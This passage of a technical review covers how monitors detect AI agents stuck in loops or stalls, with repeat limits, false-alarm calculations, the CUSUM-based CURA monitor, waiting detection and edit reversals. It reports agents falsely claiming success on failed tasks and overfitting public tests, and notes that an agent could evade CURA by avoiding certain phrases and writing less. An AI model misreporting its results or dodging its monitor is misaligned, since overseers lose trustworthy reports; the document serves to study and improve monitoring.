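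Two clicks on the same button rarely land on exactly the same pixel, so *CANDID* (2026) treats clicks as repeats if they fall within a set distance of each other, but requires an exact match for typed text and keys. When its rules find a possible loop, it asks the model whether the proposed action would continue a loop without progress. It leaves the rules' evidence out of the question to avoid influencing the answer.

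Other detectors combine the two kinds of evidence by requiring both the action and its result to repeat. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, raises an alarm in five situations:

| What recurs | Limit |
|---|---|
| The same action with the same result | 4 times |
| The same action with an error | 3 times |
| Messages from the agent, with no user input or real progress between them | 3 messages |
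| Two pairs of action and result, in alternation | 6 cycles |
| Errors because the history no longer fits in the model's context window | No number given |

When OpenHands compares two actions, it ignores identifiers and timestamps but includes the thought the agent wrote for each action. An agent that gives a new reason each time it runs the same command could therefore go unnoticed.

A click that has no effect may still return "success", so AutoControl's *Stuck-Loop Guard (Agent Loop Progress Detection)* looks for a screenshot or state fingerprint that never changes, as well as for repeated calls and alternating actions. zeptoclaw also checks both screens and actions, with limits of three unchanged screens and three identical actions within the last eight.

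Some repetition is deliberate, even when the state stays the same. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for defects in how coding agents work, counts a repeated call as a fault only if nothing of substance has changed since the previous call. It exempts tests that the agent reruns to validate its work, commands whose output varies with time, and intended batch processing. A person can usually recognise these exceptions, but a program needs a list of them or a repeat limit high enough to allow for them.

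### How the limit sets the false-alarm rate

Suppose a healthy agent leaves the state unchanged on a proportion *p* of its steps, and each step is independent of the others, like the toss of a coin. A streak of at least *k* unchanged steps can begin at the first step, with probability *p*^*k*. It can also begin at any of *N* − *k* later steps in a run of *N* steps, but only if the step before it changed something, so the probability there is (1 − *p*)*p*^*k*. The average number of such streaks in a run is therefore

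*p*^*k* [1 + (*N* − *k*)(1 − *p*)].

With *p* = ½, *N* = 50 and *k* = 5, this gives (1 + 45 × ½)/32 = 0.73. With *k* = 10 it gives (1 + 40 × ½)/1,024 = 0.02.

| Unchanged steps needed for an alarm | Average number of such streaks in a healthy 50-step run | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.06 | 98% |
| 5 | 0.73 | 55% |
| 8 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 2% |

The chance of a false alarm is lower than the average number of streaks because some runs contain more than one streak. For this agent, a limit of three would be useless and a limit of five would flag more than half of all healthy runs. Raising the limit by one step roughly halves the false alarms but delays every true alarm by one step.

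The right limit depends on the length of the run and the kind of work. Lengthening a run from 50 to 250 steps raises the average number of streaks of ten or more steps without a change from 0.02 to 0.12. If the agent leaves the state unchanged on 80% of its steps, as it might when most of them are searches, the average for a 50-step run is 0.97. The monitor would then need a limit of about 20 to bring the average below 0.1.

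Real steps are not independent, because agents work in phases. Fan and colleagues divided coding runs into finding the relevant code, reproducing the problem, fixing it and verifying the fix. An agent may read twelve files in the first phase and make twelve edits later. Half of its steps leave the files unchanged, as in the table, but all twelve come in a row, so even a limit of ten produces a false alarm. Waiting also produces streaks of unchanged steps, since an agent that checks a slow download once will usually check it again.

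Repeated actions also cluster because harnesses shorten an agent's history when it grows too long, which can remove the record of its last action. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of losing that record on 300 histories from a coding benchmark, each cut off just before the agent's next action. The model repeated its latest completed call 3.3% of the time when the history included that call and its result, and 48.8% of the time when the researchers deleted them. A formula based on coin tosses cannot capture this effect.

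Even a genuine repeat doesn't always mean that a run will fail. Chen and colleagues counted a loop whenever an agent repeated an earlier call and got the same result. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its runs with a loop and 12% of those without, so about half of its looping runs still succeeded. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 85% and 68%. An alarm at the first repeat would interrupt many runs that were going to recover.

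Repetition was a far stronger sign of failure in an experiment with Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of allowed actions without writing out any reasoning. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on 100 navigation tasks in a text game called MapReader. A repetition meant taking the same action in the same observed state for at least the third time. The state included details such as location and inventory, but left out the step number and the growing history, which change even in a loop. Jev solved all 36 tasks in which it had no repetitions, but only 3 of the 64 in which it had at least one.

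Yu and colleagues also compared limits directly. Their monitor, LoopRoute, handed control to a stronger model for two actions when Jev was about to repeat a pair of state and action too often. They tested three limits on 60 tasks from three text games:

| Times the pair had already occurred | Tasks solved, out of 60 | Requests to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 1,006 |
| 2 | 53 | 833 |
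| 3 | 47 | 975 |

Waiting for a second occurrence saved requests without losing any tasks. Waiting for a third lost six tasks and saved no additional requests, perhaps because the agent was in a worse position when it got help. With only 20 tasks from each game, these differences could be partly due to chance.

No limit helps if the damage comes before the first repeat. In a cooking game, the combination of Jev and GPT-6 Astra failed 17 of 100 tasks. All 17 failures followed an irreversible mistake by Jev, such as spoiling an ingredient, and none of the runs stayed stuck until the step limit.

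### CURA: adding up weak signs

CURA, the monitor that Kumar and colleagues built, combines several weak signs of trouble and sets its alarm threshold from real successful runs. They tested it on a desktop agent that attempted 361 OSWorld tasks, with up to 100 steps each. The agent used the model Qwen3.7-Plus in three roles to check whether each task was possible, plan it and carry it out. It solved 290 tasks and failed 71.

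In about 9,100 calls, the agent never used its tool for declaring failure. Of the 64 failed runs that ended in a claim of success, 61 mentioned no obstacle. Claims of success made within the first ten steps were true 88% of the time, compared with 41% for those made after more than fifty. The instructions may have contributed to the agent's failure to report problems, since they reserved the tool for unrecoverable errors and told the agent not to question the feasibility check. The check wrongly passed seven impossible tasks. In its reasoning, the agent correctly identified four of these as impossible, but then deferred to the check. On the same 361 tasks, a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, declared failure 142 times.

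After every step, CURA computes six signals:

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Changes of approach | How often the agent's reasoning over the last ten steps contains phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles" |
| Unusual steps | How far the step's duration, text output, reasoning length and effect on the screen differ from the same kind of action in successful runs |
| Surprise | How far the new screen differs from a prediction based on successful runs |
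| Output tokens | How much text the model produced |
| State-visit entropy | How evenly the steps are spread over the screens visited so far |
| Screen novelty | How much recent screens differ from all earlier ones |

The last two come closest to the rules for fingerprints. CURA turns each screenshot into an embedding and treats two screens as one state if their cosine similarity is at least 0.99. If *p*ᵢ is the share of steps spent in state *i*, the entropy is

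*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

With logarithms to base 2, an agent that stays on one screen has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its time equally between four screens has an entropy of 2. Entropy alone can't distinguish a loop through four screens from a single healthy visit to each, but novelty can, because the loop stops producing new screens. Novelty is a running average that gives the newest screen a weight of 0.3, so five screens in a row that exactly match earlier ones reduce it to about a sixth of its former value. Low novelty raises CURA's estimate of risk.

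Two of the six signals, the phrases and the number of output tokens, come from the agent's text, so CURA is only partly independent of the agent. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trying to evade the monitor could avoid the phrases and write less. They claim only to detect unintentional failures, and they advise developers never to train an agent against its monitor.

CURA first puts the signals on a common scale. For each signal *s*ⱼ it subtracts the normal average *μ*ⱼ and divides by the normal spread *σ*ⱼ. It then adds the results, with a plus or minus sign so that higher always means riskier:

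*S*ₜ = Σⱼ ±(*s*ⱼ,ₜ − *μ*ⱼ)/*σ*ⱼ.

A single bad step means little, so CURA accumulates the scores with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

*W*₀ = 0, *W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − 0.5).

The rule raises an alarm when the total *W*ₜ reaches a threshold *θ*. Subtracting 0.5 from each step's score makes the total drift back towards zero during normal work, and the maximum keeps a long healthy stretch from lowering the total so far that it hides a later stall. Suppose *θ* is 16.97, as in one of the tests, and every step scores 2.5. Starting from zero, the total rises by 2 per step and reaches the threshold at the ninth step. If the agent recovers after eight steps, the total falls again and there is no alarm.

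The sum grows with the number of steps rather than with time. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) tested monitors that accumulate evidence over elapsed time and found that, depending on the time between an agent's actions, they either raised an alarm constantly or never raised one. A CUSUM that counted steps gave the same result on the same data at any speed.

To set the threshold, Kumar and colleagues divided the successful runs into two groups. They used the first to learn what normal signals look like. They started with a very high threshold on the second group and lowered it gradually, using an exact statistical test at each value to check that the false-alarm rate was still below a target. They kept the last value that passed. With 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate on similar runs will be no higher than the target. The method needs no examples of failure, but without them it can't guarantee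 how many failures the monitor will catch.

| Target false-alarm rate | Threshold *θ* | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs caught | Median number of steps left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.70 | 2.4% (7 of 290) | 28.2% (20 of 71) | 42 |
| 10% | 16.97 | 6.6% (19 of 290) | 42.3% (30 of 71) | 31 |
| 20% | 5.47 | 15.9% (46 of 290) | 60.6% (43 of 71) | 19 |

At the middle setting, 30 of the 49 alarms (61%) were on failed runs. These rates come from the same successful runs that were used in setting the threshold. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the procedure 200 times and held back a third group of runs for testing, the false-alarm rate averaged 5.6% and CURA caught 41% of failures.

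CURA mostly caught long failures. It detected 17 of the 28 failures on tasks that involved several applications, but only 2 of 9 in the browser and none of the 5 in the word processor and media player. In the failures it missed, the agent typically made a quick mistake, repeated little and confidently claimed success. Checking the final state would suit such cases better.

### A near tie with counting tokens

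Failed runs tend to be longer, so the total amount of text an agent writes, measured after the run ends, separates failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.802. A score that combines eight signals, including this total, reaches 0.828, but with 71 failures the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

During a run, the combined signals did better than two simple alarms that Kumar and colleagues calibrated in the same way. One counted cumulative output tokens, and the other went off at a fixed step, such as step 40 for the 10% target. All three had similar false-alarm rates.

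| Target false-alarm rate | Failures CURA caught, out of 71 | Failures the token alarm caught | Failures the step-count alarm caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 19 | 13 |
| 10% | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| 20% | 43 | 27 | 33 |

At the strictest setting, CURA has no real advantage over counting tokens. At the middle setting, it catches six more failures, a modest gain for a monitor that has to process every screenshot. Its lead is large only at the loosest setting.

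Signs of recurrence were more useful for the weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. A measure of how often it returned to earlier states had an AUROC of 0.765, and the share of new states had an AUROC of 0.759. For the stronger agent, state-visit entropy scored 0.690 and average screen novelty 0.665, both well below the score for output tokens. The weaker agent often looped until it ran out of steps, whereas the stronger one usually stopped early and claimed success. Kumar and colleagues, who also reviewed the longest runs by hand, conclude that a loop detector must measure progress as well as count repeats.

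The threshold does not transfer well to a stronger planning model either. The false-alarm rate tripled on runs that used one, so a developer who changes the model would have to recalibrate the alarm.

### From 290 solved tasks to 305

Kumar and colleagues then used the alarm to trigger interventions by Claude Opus 5. They reran 70 of the 71 failed tasks, leaving out one they had reserved for a case study, and used the loosest of the three thresholds. When the alarm went off, Claude Opus 5 read the task, the plan, the recent steps and the current screen, and either wrote a short correction or forced the agent to make a new plan. It could intervene at most twice per run.

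The alarm went off in 38 of the 70 reruns, and the agent now solved 23 of the 70 tasks. Rerunning the same failures with Claude Opus 5 as the planner from the start also solved 23. With the alarm, the agent therefore solved as many tasks while using the stronger model in about half of the runs. Both approaches solved 17 of the same tasks, and each solved six that the other did not.

Adding 23 to the original 290 would give 313 solved tasks, but the reported total with the alarm is 305. The difference comes from false alarms. The loose threshold also flags 46 of the 290 successful runs, and a monitor in real use can't know that they would have succeeded. Kumar and colleagues reran those 46 tasks with the same kind of help, and the agent solved only 38 of them. The total is therefore

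290 − 8 + 23 = 305,

or 84.5% of the 361 tasks instead of 80.3%. In two of the eight losses, the alarm never brought in the stronger model, so ordinary variation between runs must have caused them.

The same variation makes the gain uncertain, because some failed tasks will succeed on a second attempt without help. The researchers note that thirteen changed outcomes in each approach would be consistent with this. They did not rerun the failures without help or with help at random moments. The 244 successful runs that raised no alarm also kept their original results, so none could fail on a second attempt. The tie between the two approaches is better evidence than the rise to 305.

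Stopping the agent at the alarm would have been worse than helping it. Kumar and colleagues calculate that, at a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, stopping every flagged run would save 28% of the output tokens but reduce the share of solved tasks from 80% to 72%.

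## Unchanged state without stagnation, and change without progress

A fingerprint shows whether the environment has changed. Whether the agent has made progress is a separate question, so there are four combinations:

| | Progress | No progress |
|---|---|---|
| **State unchanged** | The agent reads the relevant files before it edits any of them. An alarm would be false. | The agent clicks a greyed-out switch. An alarm would be right. |
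| **State changed** | The agent fixes a bug, and a failing test now passes. Silence is right. | The agent replaces one wrong fix with another. Silence is wrong. |

A monitor that uses only fingerprints raises a false alarm when an agent reads for a long time, and it misses an agent that keeps rewriting code without getting closer to a fix. Both errors remain even when the fingerprint has the right level of detail and correctly records whether the files changed, because a change in the files is not the same as progress.

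### Reading before editing

Most actions by coding agents leave the code unchanged. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) classified the actions in 143,209 runs. In a closer comparison of Claude Opus and GPT models on 110 tasks, changes to files made up only 11% to 20% of actions. These shares are approximate, because the classifying program's labels for the main type of action matched those of a panel of six language models in 82% of a sample.

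If a healthy agent changes a file on 15% of its steps, the formula in the previous section gives an average of 1.4 streaks of ten or more unchanged steps in a 50-step run. The monitor would need a limit of 24 steps to bring the average below 0.1, and even that may be too low, because agents tend to do much of their reading in one stretch.

An agent's reasoning effort also affects how often it changes files. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised the effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from the lowest to the highest level they tested, the average run grew from 31 to 54 actions, and the share of actions that changed files fell from 20% to 15%. Over half of the extra actions were reading and exploration. The agent also inspected its work after the last edit in 67% of runs, up from 13%. A developer who raises the effort without changing the alarm limit should expect more false alarms.

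Giving an agent more information at the start reduces how much it reads but doesn't necessarily make it edit more often. In *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026), 71% of a standard agent's actions were reading and searching. When the agent received a likely location for the bug, that share fell to 36%, but 55% of its actions were then test runs, which normally don't change the source code either.

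Some agents that never edit code really are failing. Thupakula (2026), in *Before the First Edit?*, hashed all Python files before and after every action in 76 runs of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B. Only 15 runs changed any Python code. The tasks were public software issues, which usually require an edit, so most of the other 61 probably failed. Halfway through, their hashes would have looked the same as those of an agent still reading carefully.

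### Counting new content as progress

A monitor can make this distinction better if it also tracks what the agent has read. It stores a hash of every observation and resets its stall count at step *t* if either

*F*ₜ ≠ *F*ₜ₋₁ or *h*(*o*ₜ) ∉ *K*ₜ₋₁,

where *o*ₜ is what the agent has just read and *K*ₜ₋₁ is the set of hashes of everything it read earlier. The first condition detects a change in the environment, and the second detects new information.

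The hash should cover the file's content rather than its name. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), 44% to 48% of file reads were of files the agent had already opened. Some of these reads came after an edit, when the agent had good reason to look again. The platform that Shaikh and colleagues studied once treated these rereads as aimless wandering. It now counts a reread as progress if the file has changed since the last read, and it raises an alarm after four turns with no new content and no file changes.

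Agents often read only part of a file. If an agent reads lines 1 to 100 and then lines 2 to 101, hashing each output as a whole gives two different hashes, so the second read looks new. Hashing each line separately would show that only one line was new.

Even new content may be useless. In one incident on Shaikh and colleagues' platform, the instructions for a repair pointed only to files that the agents were not allowed to change. The repair took 943 turns over 71 minutes, including 451 reads and searches. Much of that effort went into working out a cause that the platform had already found and discarded. A monitor that counts reading as progress also needs a limit on how long an agent may read without doing anything else.

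### Waiting for a long computation

In *TSAgent* (Madhavan, Sweeney and colleagues, 2026), agents search for transition states, the highest-energy arrangements that atoms pass through on the easiest path of a chemical reaction. A single calculation can take hours or days. The system saves its state, pauses while the calculation runs and resumes when it ends. The agents take no steps during the pause, so a rule that counts steps will not raise an alarm.

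Many agents instead keep checking whether the work is done. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) examined 52,953 shell commands from the logs of six developers at one company. The harness stopped 81 commands at a time limit, and 27 were loops that an agent had written to wait for a build, a test pipeline or another background task. Agents also issued 2,910 commands that only checked whether a process was still alive. A monitor can easily mistake such checks for an agent stuck in a loop.

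One remedy is to let the agent declare that it is waiting. The declaration should name the job, a sign that the job has ended, and a deadline. For a ten-minute software update, the sign might be a new version number and the deadline might be twenty minutes. The monitor pauses its stall count until the sign appears or the deadline passes. Without a deadline, an agent could avoid every alarm by reporting that it was waiting. The Agent Status Protocol described earlier has this weakness.

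A job can also stall while the agent waits for it. Madhavan and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation that should reduce the forces on the atoms to a target value. The largest force falls quickly at first, then stays above the target for more than 120 rounds. The planning agent restarts the calculation with smaller movements. A monitor could track the largest force during a declared wait instead of relying on the deadline alone.

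### Computing or waiting for an answer

Some commands never finish because they are waiting for input, such as confirmation to delete a file, and nobody is there to provide it. From the outside, such a command looks much like a long computation, because neither produces output. Yang, Yang and colleagues built a program, also called RECEIPT, that tells them apart by checking with the operating system what each process is waiting for.

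Ten times a second, RECEIPT checks every thread of the command. (A thread is a sequence of instructions that a program can run alongside others.) It looks for a thread that meets three conditions:

1. The thread has paused in a request for input.
2. At least one source it is waiting for is an input that RECEIPT controls, such as the keyboard input of the terminal.
3. None of the sources is something else that could wake it, such as a network connection.

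The last two conditions are that the thread is waiting for at least one input that RECEIPT controls, and that it is not waiting for any source that another party could supply. RECEIPT reports a wait once all three conditions have held for one second in which the command printed nothing and the thread used almost no processor time. A long calculation fails the first condition, and a slow download fails the second or third.

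The researchers tested this on 120 commands that display a question at a terminal and 119 that do not, including long computations and network waits. RECEIPT reported 102 of the 120 (85.0%), with a median delay of 1.1 seconds, and raised no false alarms. Two methods that searched the command's output for questions found 67% and 68%. Of the 18 commands that RECEIPT missed, 15 exited or acted without waiting when RECEIPT launched them. The other three drew an animated spinner while they waited, so they were never silent for a full second.

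A simple watchdog that ended every command after one second without output stopped 82 of the 119 commands that had not prompted for input. Real harnesses wait longer. For example, Claude Code moves a command to the background after 120 seconds, and Gemini CLI stops one after 300 seconds without output. The result shows that a lack of output is a poor sign of a stall, but it doesn't measure how many healthy commands those harnesses interrupt.

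Many harnesses avoid the endless wait by closing the command's input, so a program that prompts for an answer immediately receives an end-of-input signal. But with closed input, 18 of 156 commands that normally prompt for an answer returned a success code without doing what they were supposed to do, including a cleanup command that removed nothing. A fingerprint of the files would have shown that nothing had changed.

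Telling the agent about the wait also made its claims more accurate. Yang, Yang and colleagues had five models try 15 tasks three times each, and in every task a question came before the necessary action. With closed input, the agents solved 153 of the 225 attempts and made 34 false claims of success. With RECEIPT, they solved 176 and made 9 false claims. The researchers designed the tasks and used older open models, so the gain may be different for current agents on ordinary work.

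RECEIPT cannot predict whether a computation will end. An endless computation and a useful one both keep the processor busy, so the monitor still needs a deadline.

### Tasks whose product is an answer

Some tasks, such as reviewing a contract, require an answer but no change to the environment, so the fingerprint stays the same even if the agent does them well.

Users of the code editor Cursor have run into false alarms on tasks of this kind. In *False positive loop detection when using custom model (qwen3-coder-plus)*, a user asked an agent to list duplicated code in a project. The agent read different files in each turn but introduced each group of reads with almost the same explanation, and Cursor stopped it for looping. The user suspected that the detector was comparing the explanations instead of the tool calls. A Cursor employee called the case a "known false positive". The problem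 disappeared after changes to Cursor, the model and the user's server, so it is unclear which change fixed it.

The answer itself can also be repetitive. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user asked for an internet address in binary, which required at least 80 zeros in a row. Cursor treated the zeros as a repeating pattern and cut off the answer. Staff said this looked like a false positive, and the user found that the full answer appeared if the model put it in a code block.

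The alarm was less clearly wrong in *Too aggressive loop detection*, a thread about an agent that kept trying to click a button beyond the edge of the page. Staff acknowledged a "known issue", especially in the browser, where Cursor had also stopped the game-playing agent described earlier. But another user found such interruptions useful, because an agent retrying an off-screen button can use many tokens without making progress. These threads are user complaints, so they do not show how often Cursor's detector is wrong.

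For tasks that should end in an answer, a monitor can ignore unchanged states and count new content instead. For other tasks, it can set the limit on unchanged steps from successful runs of the same kind, as Kumar and colleagues did for CURA. It might raise an alarm after three unchanged steps when an agent is filling in a form, but only after more than twenty when an agent is coding.

### A stall detector that hashed a constant

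If a detector's fingerprint can't change, the detector will raise false alarms whatever its limit is. Shaikh and colleagues found this fault in their own platform, which divides a software project into components and has agents work on each one. Their study covers 147 incidents across 81 identified runs, and the platform's builders diagnosed the incidents themselves.

When a repair failed, the stall detector hashed the identifiers in the failure report. For one class of failures, the only identifier was the name of the check that had failed. This name was the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none, so in the third round of every repair by a model, the detector declared the repair stalled.

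In one run, the agents had finished all six components and the platform was testing whether they worked together. The run ended with only three. The leading component was improving when the detector stopped its repair:

| Test results, in order | What the detector hashed |
|---|---|
| The test program crashed before it could run any tests | Name of the failing check |
| Five tests failed | The same name |
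| Two tests failed and three newly passed | The same name |

A single missing dictionary key caused the last two failures. A second safeguard should have saved the component by granting extra attempts when the number of failures fell, but it read the same constant name, so it always counted one failure and never granted an attempt.

When the team replayed other recorded failures, they found two more repair procedures that hashed a constant. Both would also have produced a false alarm on the third round.

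Shaikh and colleagues conclude that a monitor may stop a run only on "evidence capable of moving". They also propose measuring the share of a detector's decisions that rest on evidence that isn't entirely constant. Before the fix, this share was zero for four repair procedures. The platform now keeps a list of the identifiers that each procedure repeats unchanged and discards evidence that consists only of these. If no evidence remains, the detector uses more detailed diagnostic information. The stall detector and the safeguard for extra attempts now use the same function, so their assessments of what a round achieved can't differ.

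The team tested the fix in both directions, using one recorded repair that was making progress and one that was truly stuck:

| Version of the detector | Repair that was making progress | Repair that was stuck |
|---|---|---|
| With the whole fix | Continues | Stops |
| Without the rule against constant evidence | Stops on round three | |
| Without the fallback | | Never stops |

The test needs both healthy and stalled runs, because a detector that never raises an alarm would pass on healthy runs alone. Any developer with a suitable recording of each can repeat the test before deploying a detector.

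### When the alarm is right but the agent is not at fault

The constant hash was one of twelve incidents in which the platform's rules blocked correct work. In the most wasteful one, a wrong diagnosis limited an agent to a set of files that didn't include the one with the defect. The agent could neither read nor edit that file, and it spent 107 turns without an accepted edit.

In another incident, a final test used the wrong method to log in to the software the agents had built. The software correctly refused access, and the platform sent the work back for repair six times in about an hour, with the same error each time. In such cases the run really is stuck and an alarm is justified, but nothing the agent is allowed to do will change the signal.

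Conversely, a run can succeed despite many stall verdicts. Shaikh and colleagues describe in full the run of four hours and fifty-five minutes mentioned in the first section, which had five components and two attempts. Its records contain 23 stall verdicts and 12 cases where a component failed for good within an attempt. During the first attempt, nine scheduling cycles in a row ended in failure. The second attempt passed all 21 required checks, and the final review agent approved the result fourteen minutes after rejecting an earlier version.

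The run could continue after 23 verdicts because a verdict did not automatically end the work. Three times, the platform gave the repair another round with a stronger model. Shaikh and colleagues present this as the system working as designed, but they did not classify the verdicts as true or false. Some may have been false alarms and others real stalls that the agents later overcame.

The study is good evidence that these failures can happen, because in most incidents the team removed the fix and reproduced the failure. It is weak evidence about how common they are or how much the fixes help, because the platform was changing for other reasons at the same time, there was no comparison group, and the team was more likely to record interesting failures than routine ones.

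### Edits that undo each other

An agent can also change the environment at nearly every step without getting anywhere. The simplest case is an edit that the agent later reverses. If it reverses everything, the fingerprint returns to an old value and a visit count can detect the loop. Often, however, something else has changed in the meantime. In this invented example, an agent works on a project with a function called load:

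| After turn | Function load | Function retry | Instructions for users | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Present | Absent | Version 1 | 41d0 |
| 1 | Present | Present | Version 1 | 9be3 |
| 2 | Absent | Present | Version 1 | c275 |
| 3 | Present | Absent | Version 2 | e80a |

After three turns, the code is back where it started, but no fingerprint has recurred because the agent also edited the instructions.

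To detect this, the monitor has to track parts of the code separately. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) proposes several measures. One counts elements that the agent creates and later deletes. If *N*₀ is the set of elements at the start and *N*ₜ⁻ the set deleted in turn *t*, the count is

Σₜ |*N*ₜ⁻ \ *N*₀|.

In the example, this gives 1, for the function retry. A second measure counts elements that are present, then absent, then present again, which also gives 1, for load. A third calculates how much of each new edit modifies code the agent has already changed.

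*Your Wish Is My Commit* treats an element that the agent adds and then removes as one that was never needed. That seems too strict, since programmers often add a few lines to investigate a bug and delete them once they have found it. A monitor should therefore look for repeated reversals rather than react to a single one.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, measured how common such reversals are in systems that repeatedly modify programs and build on those that score well. Across 121 runs of 100 rounds each, on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming, about 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. Nearly every run contained such restored lines, so their presence alone can't separate stalled runs from healthy ones. A monitor would need to know the system's normal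 rate of restored lines.

The pattern appears in other coding agents too. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) found that agents more often reversed successful edits in tasks they failed to solve. It also describes an agent that tried and failed to edit the same file 183 times before reaching its cost limit. Fingerprinting the files would have caught the second case, because none of the edits took effect.

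Several agents working on the same code can undo each other's work. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) counts an "overwrite" when one agent removes at least half of the lines that the previous agent has just added. It counts a "redo" when one agent adds at least three lines, another removes them and the next turn restores them. Both were more common when agents could see who had made each change, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook another agent's work for a failed attempt at their own task.

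Changes can also make the result worse. On Shaikh and colleagues' platform, a fault in two components once led the system to reopen five, and the agents damaged working code in the other three. In Park and Choi's sign-up experiment, some edits drove visitors away.

### Growing logs

Some monitors treat a growing log file as a sign of progress. Bernstein's *ProgressWatch*, part of a program that runs command-line coding agents, checks the log of each agent's session. If the file gets larger or its modification time advances, it counts the agent as making progress. It reports a stall after 120 seconds without growth and recommends ending the process after 300 seconds.

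Monitoring for changes can catch a frozen agent without knowledge of the task. But if each of the verifier's 54 identical calls added a line to its log, the alarm would not have gone off, because the calls came only seconds apart. ProgressWatch could also stop a healthy agent whose test suite takes six minutes and writes nothing to the session log until it finishes.

### Rotation through different wrong approaches

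The hardest case is an agent that never repeats itself closely enough to trigger a rule. In testing CURA, Kumar and colleagues reviewed long runs of their desktop agent by hand to see whether counting actions would be enough. Six of the 71 failed runs had used all 100 steps, and the researchers judged four of these to be loops. In three of them, the agent returned to the same spreadsheet tool about every 15 steps while switching between mouse clicks, macros and scripts. In the fourth, it typed the same piece of code five times. In the other two runs, the agent was still trying genuinely different things when it ran out of steps.

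The researchers then considered a rule that identifies a loop if three conditions hold:

- The same sequence of three actions occurs at least three times.
- The repetitions span more than 40 steps.
- At most 8 of the last 20 actions are new.

This rule agreed with the manual review on 12 of 15 long runs. It raised false alarms on legitimate repetitive work, such as formatting the cells of a table one at a time. It also missed agents that moved from one wrong approach to another, because they never repeated a sequence of actions.

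Fifteen runs of one agent are too few to estimate the rule's accuracy, but these two kinds of error would be difficult to remove by adjusting the numbers, because a stricter rule would miss more of the rotating agents and a looser one would interrupt more of the table formatting. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a practical loop detector needs a signal of progress, such as a milestone or a change in a file's state.

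Checking the file for changes would help show that an agent formatting a table is still working, since each newly formatted cell changes the document. It would also help detect a stalled agent that rotates through wrong approaches without managing to save a change. But if each wrong approach changes the file in a different way, the monitor has to check whether the agent has reached a milestone.

### What stronger signals cost

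A milestone is a result that brings the task closer to completion and that the monitor can check. For a coding agent, the most common one is a test that passes for the first time. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) uses passed tests to decide when to end long runs. After eight hours, a run ends if its best score so far has risen by less than 0.5% of the active tests in the last two hours. If *B*(*t*) is the largest number of tests passed up to hour *t* and *N* the number of active tests, the condition is

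*B*(*t*) − *B*(*t* − 2) < 0.005*N*.

With 1,000 tests, the agents must pass at least five more than their previous best every two hours. Because the rule uses the best score, an agent gets no credit for breaking a test and then repairing it. It also gets none for trying a series of wrong fixes, however much code it changes.

Passing tests does not always indicate progress. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs that had improved on a programming contest's public tests, this time using private ones. Two of the four systems they examined had overfit the public tests on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, a system gained points on the public tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the private ones.

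The number of passed tests can also stay the same during real progress. In the repair that Shaikh and colleagues' detector stopped, the agent first fixed a crash that had kept the tests from running. Five tests then failed, and none seems to have passed before or after the fix. Hashing the full list of test results would have recorded the improvement.

Tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code create false changes. Shaikh and colleagues' platform therefore stores each result with fingerprints of the code, the installed software and the test itself. If two results differ but all three fingerprints match, the platform sets the evidence aside.

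Each stronger signal requires somebody to define more about the task:

| Signal | What somebody has to define | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the saved files | Which files matter | Counts useless and harmful edits |
| Tests passed | A set of tests and a minimum gain | Can reward code that fits only those tests |
| Requirements met | A list for each task and a check for each item | Can stay still for a long time between items |
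| Validation by an expert criterion | The criterion and a way to compute it | Often arrives only near the end |

A list of requirements is the most flexible signal but takes the most work, because every new task needs its own list. The agent could write the list itself, as Kumar and colleagues' planning model did when it divided tasks into milestones. But a program outside the agent has to check each milestone, or the signal is only the agent's own report of its progress. The checks can also be wrong, as several of the twelve incidents on Shaikh and colleagues' platform show.

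Some fields already have a good criterion, but applying it takes a lot of work. To confirm a transition state, Madhavan and colleagues' system calculates how the atoms vibrate and requires exactly one imaginary frequency, which indicates that the energy falls in one direction and rises in all others. This is a much better test than whether the agent finished its plan, but it requires a further calculation and a candidate structure to test. Until the agent has a candidate, the monitor has to use a weaker signal, such as whether the forces on the atoms are falling.

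Cheap signals are also easier to satisfy without doing useful work: an agent rewarded for change may produce empty change.

Running a full set of tests after every step would be slow, but the results of reliable tests can change only if the code or its surroundings change. A monitor can therefore take a fingerprint of both after each step and run the tests only when the fingerprint is new.

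## What a monitor does after the alarm, and whether it helps

An alarm is only useful if the harness responds to it, with anything from a one-line message to ending the run. Stronger responses can help a stuck agent more, but they also do more damage when the alarm is false.

### Responses from weakest to strongest

Here is how a harness might respond to an agent that keeps clicking the greyed-out update switch:

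| Response | Example | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that nothing changed | "Your last three clicks did not change this window" | A few words of context, and perhaps doubt about a sound plan |
| Require another kind of action | Use the keyboard instead of the mouse | A step or two, and the agent may drop an action that was working |
| Require another strategy | Look for the setting in a different program | The agent abandons half-finished work |
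| Ask a model judge | A second model reads the recent steps and decides whether the agent is stuck | One model call, or more if the judge is wrong too |
| Hand over to a stronger model | The stronger model writes a new plan or takes the next few steps | The price of that model, and possibly a worse plan |
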